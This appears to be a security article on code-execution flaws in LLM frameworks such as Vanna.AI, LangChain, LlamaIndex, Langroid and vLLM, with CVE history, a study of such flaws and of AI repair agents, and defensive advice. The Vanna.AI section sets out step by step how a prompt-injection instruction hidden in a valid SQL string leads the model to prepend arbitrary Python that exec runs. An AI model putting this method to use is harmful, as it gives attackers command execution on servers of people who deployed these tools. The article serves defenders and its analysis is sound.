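LangChain announces on the download page for version 0.4.2, from May 2026, that the experimental package "is being sunset". The page also has an older warning that portions of the code "may be dangerous if not properly deployed in a sandboxed environment". It advises users not to put the package into production without taking precautions and talking to their security team. Some components carry their own security notices, but the page cautions that a component without one may still be unsafe.

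The code repository has been read-only since late May, so any new bypass of the blocklists is unlikely to be fixed. In June 2026, ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, still counted about 2.5 million downloads of the package in a month and 51 other packages that depend on it. Automated builds inflate download counts, and most people who install the package probably want something other than PALChain. Safety lists version 0.4.2 as secure, which is correct in that no CVE applies to it, but PALChain will still run untrusted code if a developer turns the setting on and leaves out the sandbox.

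LangChain's *May 2026* (2026) newsletter announced that the company's own isolated environments for running agents' code were generally available. The company now offers the isolation that its 2023 security notice had left to users. It retired the package in the same month as the announcement.

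## Vanna.AI and later frameworks

Vanna.AI is an open-source Python library for querying databases in ordinary language. To draw charts, it also ran Python code written by a model, and a developer could easily have adopted the library without realising this. Developers who chose PALChain, by contrast, wanted a component that runs programs.

Security researchers at the software company JFrog found that they could run code on the server through Vanna.AI's charts, according to *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024). They had expected to find a way to slip harmful commands into the database.

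### Two calls to the model

An application passes the user's question to a Vanna function called `ask`, which works in four steps:

1. Vanna puts the question into a prompt that requests a query in SQL, the usual language for database commands, and the model writes one.
2. Vanna runs the query and stores the result as a table.
3. Vanna builds a second prompt from the question, the query, and the names and types of the table's columns. This prompt requests Python code that charts the table with Plotly, a graphics library.
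4. Vanna passes the model's reply to exec and collects the finished chart.

The second prompt contains the user's full question and the query, which may repeat parts of the question. Vanna placed both in the system message and put its own request for charting code in the user message. Model developers generally train chat models to give the system message more weight, so this arrangement probably helped attackers.

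Before calling exec, Vanna passed the reply through a function named `_sanitize_plotly_code`. Despite its name, it did not stop JFrog's attack.

### An instruction inside valid SQL

The researchers first asked the model to treat all previous instructions as a joke and laugh. The model's reply was laughter, which Vanna sent to the database as a query, and the database rejected it with a syntax error. This unintentionally blocked the attack, which could continue only if the model's first reply was valid SQL.

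It was a weak filter, because valid SQL can carry any text at all. A query does not have to read from a table. It can simply return a piece of text:

```sql
SELECT 'Good morning'
```

The database treats the text between the quotation marks as data, so the query succeeds even if that text contains an instruction. Vanna then copies the whole query into the second prompt. Nothing forces the model to treat quoted text as data, so it may follow the instruction.

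JFrog requested a query of this kind containing an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a certain line of Python. The model added the line and then wrote the charting code as usual. The extra line didn't conflict with the task, so JFrog didn't need to make the model ignore its other instructions.

Their line only listed the files in the server's current directory, but any other Python would have run too. It could use Python's os module without importing it, presumably because Vanna passed its own global names to exec, including the modules it had already loaded. A ban on import statements, such as PALChain's, would not have blocked it.

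Restricting the database would not have helped either. The query reads no table and changes nothing, so a read-only account can run it, and a check that allows only SELECT statements would accept it.

The `ask` method ran the charting step by default because its `visualize` setting was True unless the developer changed it. NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail* (2024) lists this default as a condition of the flaw. Visitors' input could still reach `exec` in an application that only needed tables and never displayed a chart. Setting `visualize` to False would have removed `exec` from `ask` without removing any feature the application used.

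### Two CVE numbers and a hardening guide

JFrog's entry for the flaw, CVE-2024-5565, appeared on 31 May 2024. Tong Liu, the lead author of the LLMSmith study, found the flaw independently and reported it through huntr, which led to CVE-2024-5826 on 27 June. JFrog's entry attributes the flaw to prompt injection, while INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024) identifies the lack of a sandbox as the root cause. INCIBE's diagnosis is more useful to developers because they can add a sandbox but cannot make a model immune to prompt injection.

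The scores differ as well. GitLab's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) lists 8.1 and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-562* (2026) lists 9.8 for Liu's entry. The two assessments differ only in attack complexity, which is high in the first and low in the second. Under the CVSS rules, high complexity means success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A model's reply is arguably such a condition, since the same prompt can produce different replies. But an attacker whose prompt fails can send it again, so the low rating seems more realistic.

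Vanna's maintainer responded to JFrog with a *Hardening Guide*, which explains that the default settings are meant for quickly setting up a personal tool or prototype, and that the charting function can generate any Python code. Developers who expose it to users should run it in a sandbox. They can also override the function that requests charting code so that it returns an empty string, and Vanna will then draw a standard chart without using the model.

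The override is a good fix because it prevents the attacker's code from running, takes only a few lines, and sacrifices only the custom charts. It also protects Vanna's built-in web application. Changing `visualize` in `ask` would not, because the application calls the charting functions directly. The starter web pages had no login system, so anyone who could reach one could ask questions. But the override protects only developers who have read the guide, and Vanna could have made the standard charts the default and left model-written ones as an option.

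### Whether later versions changed the code

The vulnerability was not fixed, although the version ranges in the two entries suggest it was. GitLab's range ends at 0.5.5 and OSV's at 0.6.2, but these limits are probably as arbitrary as the one for LLMMathChain. In May 2026, GitLab still listed no solution.

By then Vanna had released version 2.0, a complete rewrite. Vanna's *Migration Guide* describes replacing `ask` with an agent that chooses among separate tools. The new charting tool takes a file name, a chart type, two column names and a title as arguments, according to Vanna's *Custom Charts* page. Vanna labels that page as AI-generated placeholder text that may be inaccurate. If the description is correct, the model no longer writes code to draw a chart.

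However, the old code stayed in the package, in a folder named `legacy`. In March 2026, the researcher Goku reported in *vanna.ai vanna 2.0.2 Remote command execution* (2026) that a malicious prompt could still insert Python statements into the charting code and have `exec` run them. The report became CVE-2026-4511. The vendor did not respond, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4511* (2026). Eight days after the entry appeared, Vanna archived its public repository, which is now read-only.

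| Entry | Published | Versions listed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-5565 | 31 May 2024 | Up to 0.5.5 | 8.1 |
| CVE-2024-5826 | 27 June 2024 | Up to 0.6.2 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-4511 | 21 March 2026 | Up to 2.0.2 | 6.3 (CVSS 3), 2.1 (CVSS 4) |

All three entries describe model-written charting code that reaches exec. A score of 2.1 (low) is hard to reconcile with an attacker running commands on the server, and a company that patches only high and critical flaws would have ignored this one.

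An application built on the new agent probably avoids the flaw. Vanna also supplies an adapter that connects an old application to the new agent. The adapter passes on tools for running SQL and searching saved examples, with no mention of charts. But an application that still calls the old `ask` function has the same exposure as in 2024, whichever version of Vanna it uses.

### LlamaIndex, Langroid and vLLM

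LlamaIndex had a similar flaw in 2023. PandasQueryEngine, its component for querying tables, passed model-written Python to exec (CVE-2023-39662). LlamaIndex's developers responded by restricting what the code could use, but Liu and colleagues bypassed those restrictions.

Langroid, a framework for building agents, passed model output to pandas.eval, a function that computes formulas over the columns of a table. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong et al., 2026) explains that an attacker could induce a Langroid agent to write a malicious expression into the calculation field of its query plan, and pandas.eval could then run commands on the host (CVE-2025-46725). The flaw resembles LLMMathChain's problem with numexpr two years earlier. Since version 0.53.15, Langroid has checked such expressions before evaluating them, and its developers have added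 warnings to the documentation.

The flaw in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, is different because the affected feature did not need to run code. To use a tool, a model writes the tool's name and arguments as text, and a parser turns the text into a structured request. The parser for Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder model had to determine the type of each argument, such as whether `12` was a number or a string. If the application had not declared a type that the parser recognised, the parser called eval on the argument's text to determine the type (CVE-2025-9141).

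When the contributor ranpox (2025) submitted the parser on 22 July 2025, an automated AI reviewer labelled the call to eval a critical vulnerability. It also pointed out that the call was unnecessary, since the parser could treat any value it failed to convert as a string. A maintainer merged the code later that day, bypassing the normal process "to unblock model usage".

vLLM (2025) published a security advisory on 20 August, with a fix in version 0.10.1.1. The parser now uses `ast.literal_eval`, a standard Python function that accepts only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists, and cannot call other functions. Unlike numexpr's filter, this is an allowlist, and it gave up nothing the parser needed.

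A vLLM server was vulnerable only if its operator had turned on automatic tool use and selected that parser. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the model writes its arguments freely in automatic mode, but in two other modes vLLM forces them to match the declared format. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates it below critical because the attacker needs valid login credentials. Visitors to a public chatbot may still be able to exploit it, because the chatbot logs in to the server itself and passes on whatever they type.

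### A count of the flaws that need a model

To count the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities in AI software, Ma and colleagues searched three public databases and collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components on huntr's list of bounty targets. Five researchers independently examined each vulnerability, tracing the path from the attacker's input to the sink, and then discussed their disagreements until they settled them.

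They found 41, or 1.4% of the total. In 20 of these, the application ran code or expressions the model wrote. Seven involved model-written database queries, and seven involved an agent's choice or use of tools. In four, the application displayed the model's output unsafely, and in the last three, including vLLM's, it parsed the output unsafely.

The share is smaller than the 4.5% that Wang and colleagues attributed to unvalidated output. The two studies covered different software, and Ma and colleagues excluded any case without enough evidence that the attack needed a model.

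Of the 41 vulnerabilities, 21 (51.2%) had critical scores, a larger share than among the other vulnerabilities in the comparison. This is expected if half of the 41 let an attacker run code. But CVSS scores assume the reasonable worst case, and assessors can differ widely, as in Vanna's three entries, so the share of critical scores is weak evidence about the danger to a typical application.

### Can AI agents repair them?

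The same researchers tested whether AI could repair the 41 flaws. They paired each of five repair programs with each of four models and gave all 20 pairings a description of each flaw, without any hint of the official repair. A patch counted as a success only if the software still built, every attack in the tests failed and every legitimate function in the tests still worked. The attacks replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, so the tests measured whether the code was safe once a model had produced such output.

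On average, the pairings repaired 25.8% of the flaws, about 11 percentage points less than for 75 other vulnerabilities in language-model software. The best pairing, the agent OpenHands with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41. It repaired 15 of the 20 flaws involving generated code and expressions, but only two of the seven involving database queries. With the much older GPT-4o, OpenHands repaired three of the 41. Given that gap and the progress of models since the test, the best current systems would probably repair more.

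The kinds of failure will probably stay relevant for longer. Depending on the repair program, 27% to 44% of failed attempts kept the software working but left an attack open, and another 11% to 25% stopped the attacks but broke legitimate functionality.

In CVE-2024-12911, for example, LlamaIndex ran model-written queries in SQLite, a small database engine that works inside the application. SQLite's ATTACH DATABASE command opens another database file and creates it if it doesn't exist, so an attacker could use it to create files on the server. The AI agent's patch failed because it rejected every query that contained a dangerous word, including harmless queries such as one that reads a column named `attach` from a table of emails.

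LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authorizer, a function that the application supplies and SQLite calls to check each action while preparing a query. Their function refuses the attach action and allows ordinary reads. By then SQLite has already parsed `attach` as either a command or a column name, so the check doesn't depend on how the query is spelled.

This approach suits SQL better than Python, because SQLite has a fixed list of actions and checks each one itself.

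### NVIDIA's advice on exec and eval

In October 2025, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which had published the attack on LLMMathChain two years earlier, listed running model-written code among the most serious problems it kept finding. Developers often start by using exec or eval for charts, as Vanna did, and sometimes extend them to calculations, database queries and data analysis. The team warned that placing the call deep in a library and adding filters around it does not make it safe, because an attacker can hide a command under several layers of obfuscation.

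The team's advice is to avoid exec and eval, work out from the model's reply what it intends, and match that intention to a fixed set of permitted functions. For Vanna's charts, a simplified version might look like this:

```python
charts = {"bar": px.bar, "line": px.line, "scatter": px.scatter}

choice = json.loads(reply)
# {"chart": "bar", "x": "month", "y": "sales"}

if choice["x"] in df.columns and choice["y"] in df.columns:
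    draw = charts[choice["chart"]]
    fig = draw(df, x=choice["x"], y=choice["y"])
```

Here `px` is Plotly's charting module and `df` is the table of results. `json.loads` parses the reply as data without running any of it. An attacker with full control of the reply can choose a misleading chart or cause an error, but cannot add a fourth function to the list. Vanna 2.0's charting tool seems to work the same way. This design limits users to the chart types the developer included.

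The team recommends an isolated sandbox for products that have to run code nobody can list in advance. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes one option, which is to run the code in the user's browser with Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside the browser's sandbox and can install Plotly. Malicious charting code would then run on the viewer's computer, away from the server's files and secret keys. The application would still have to send the browser only data that the viewer is allowed to see.
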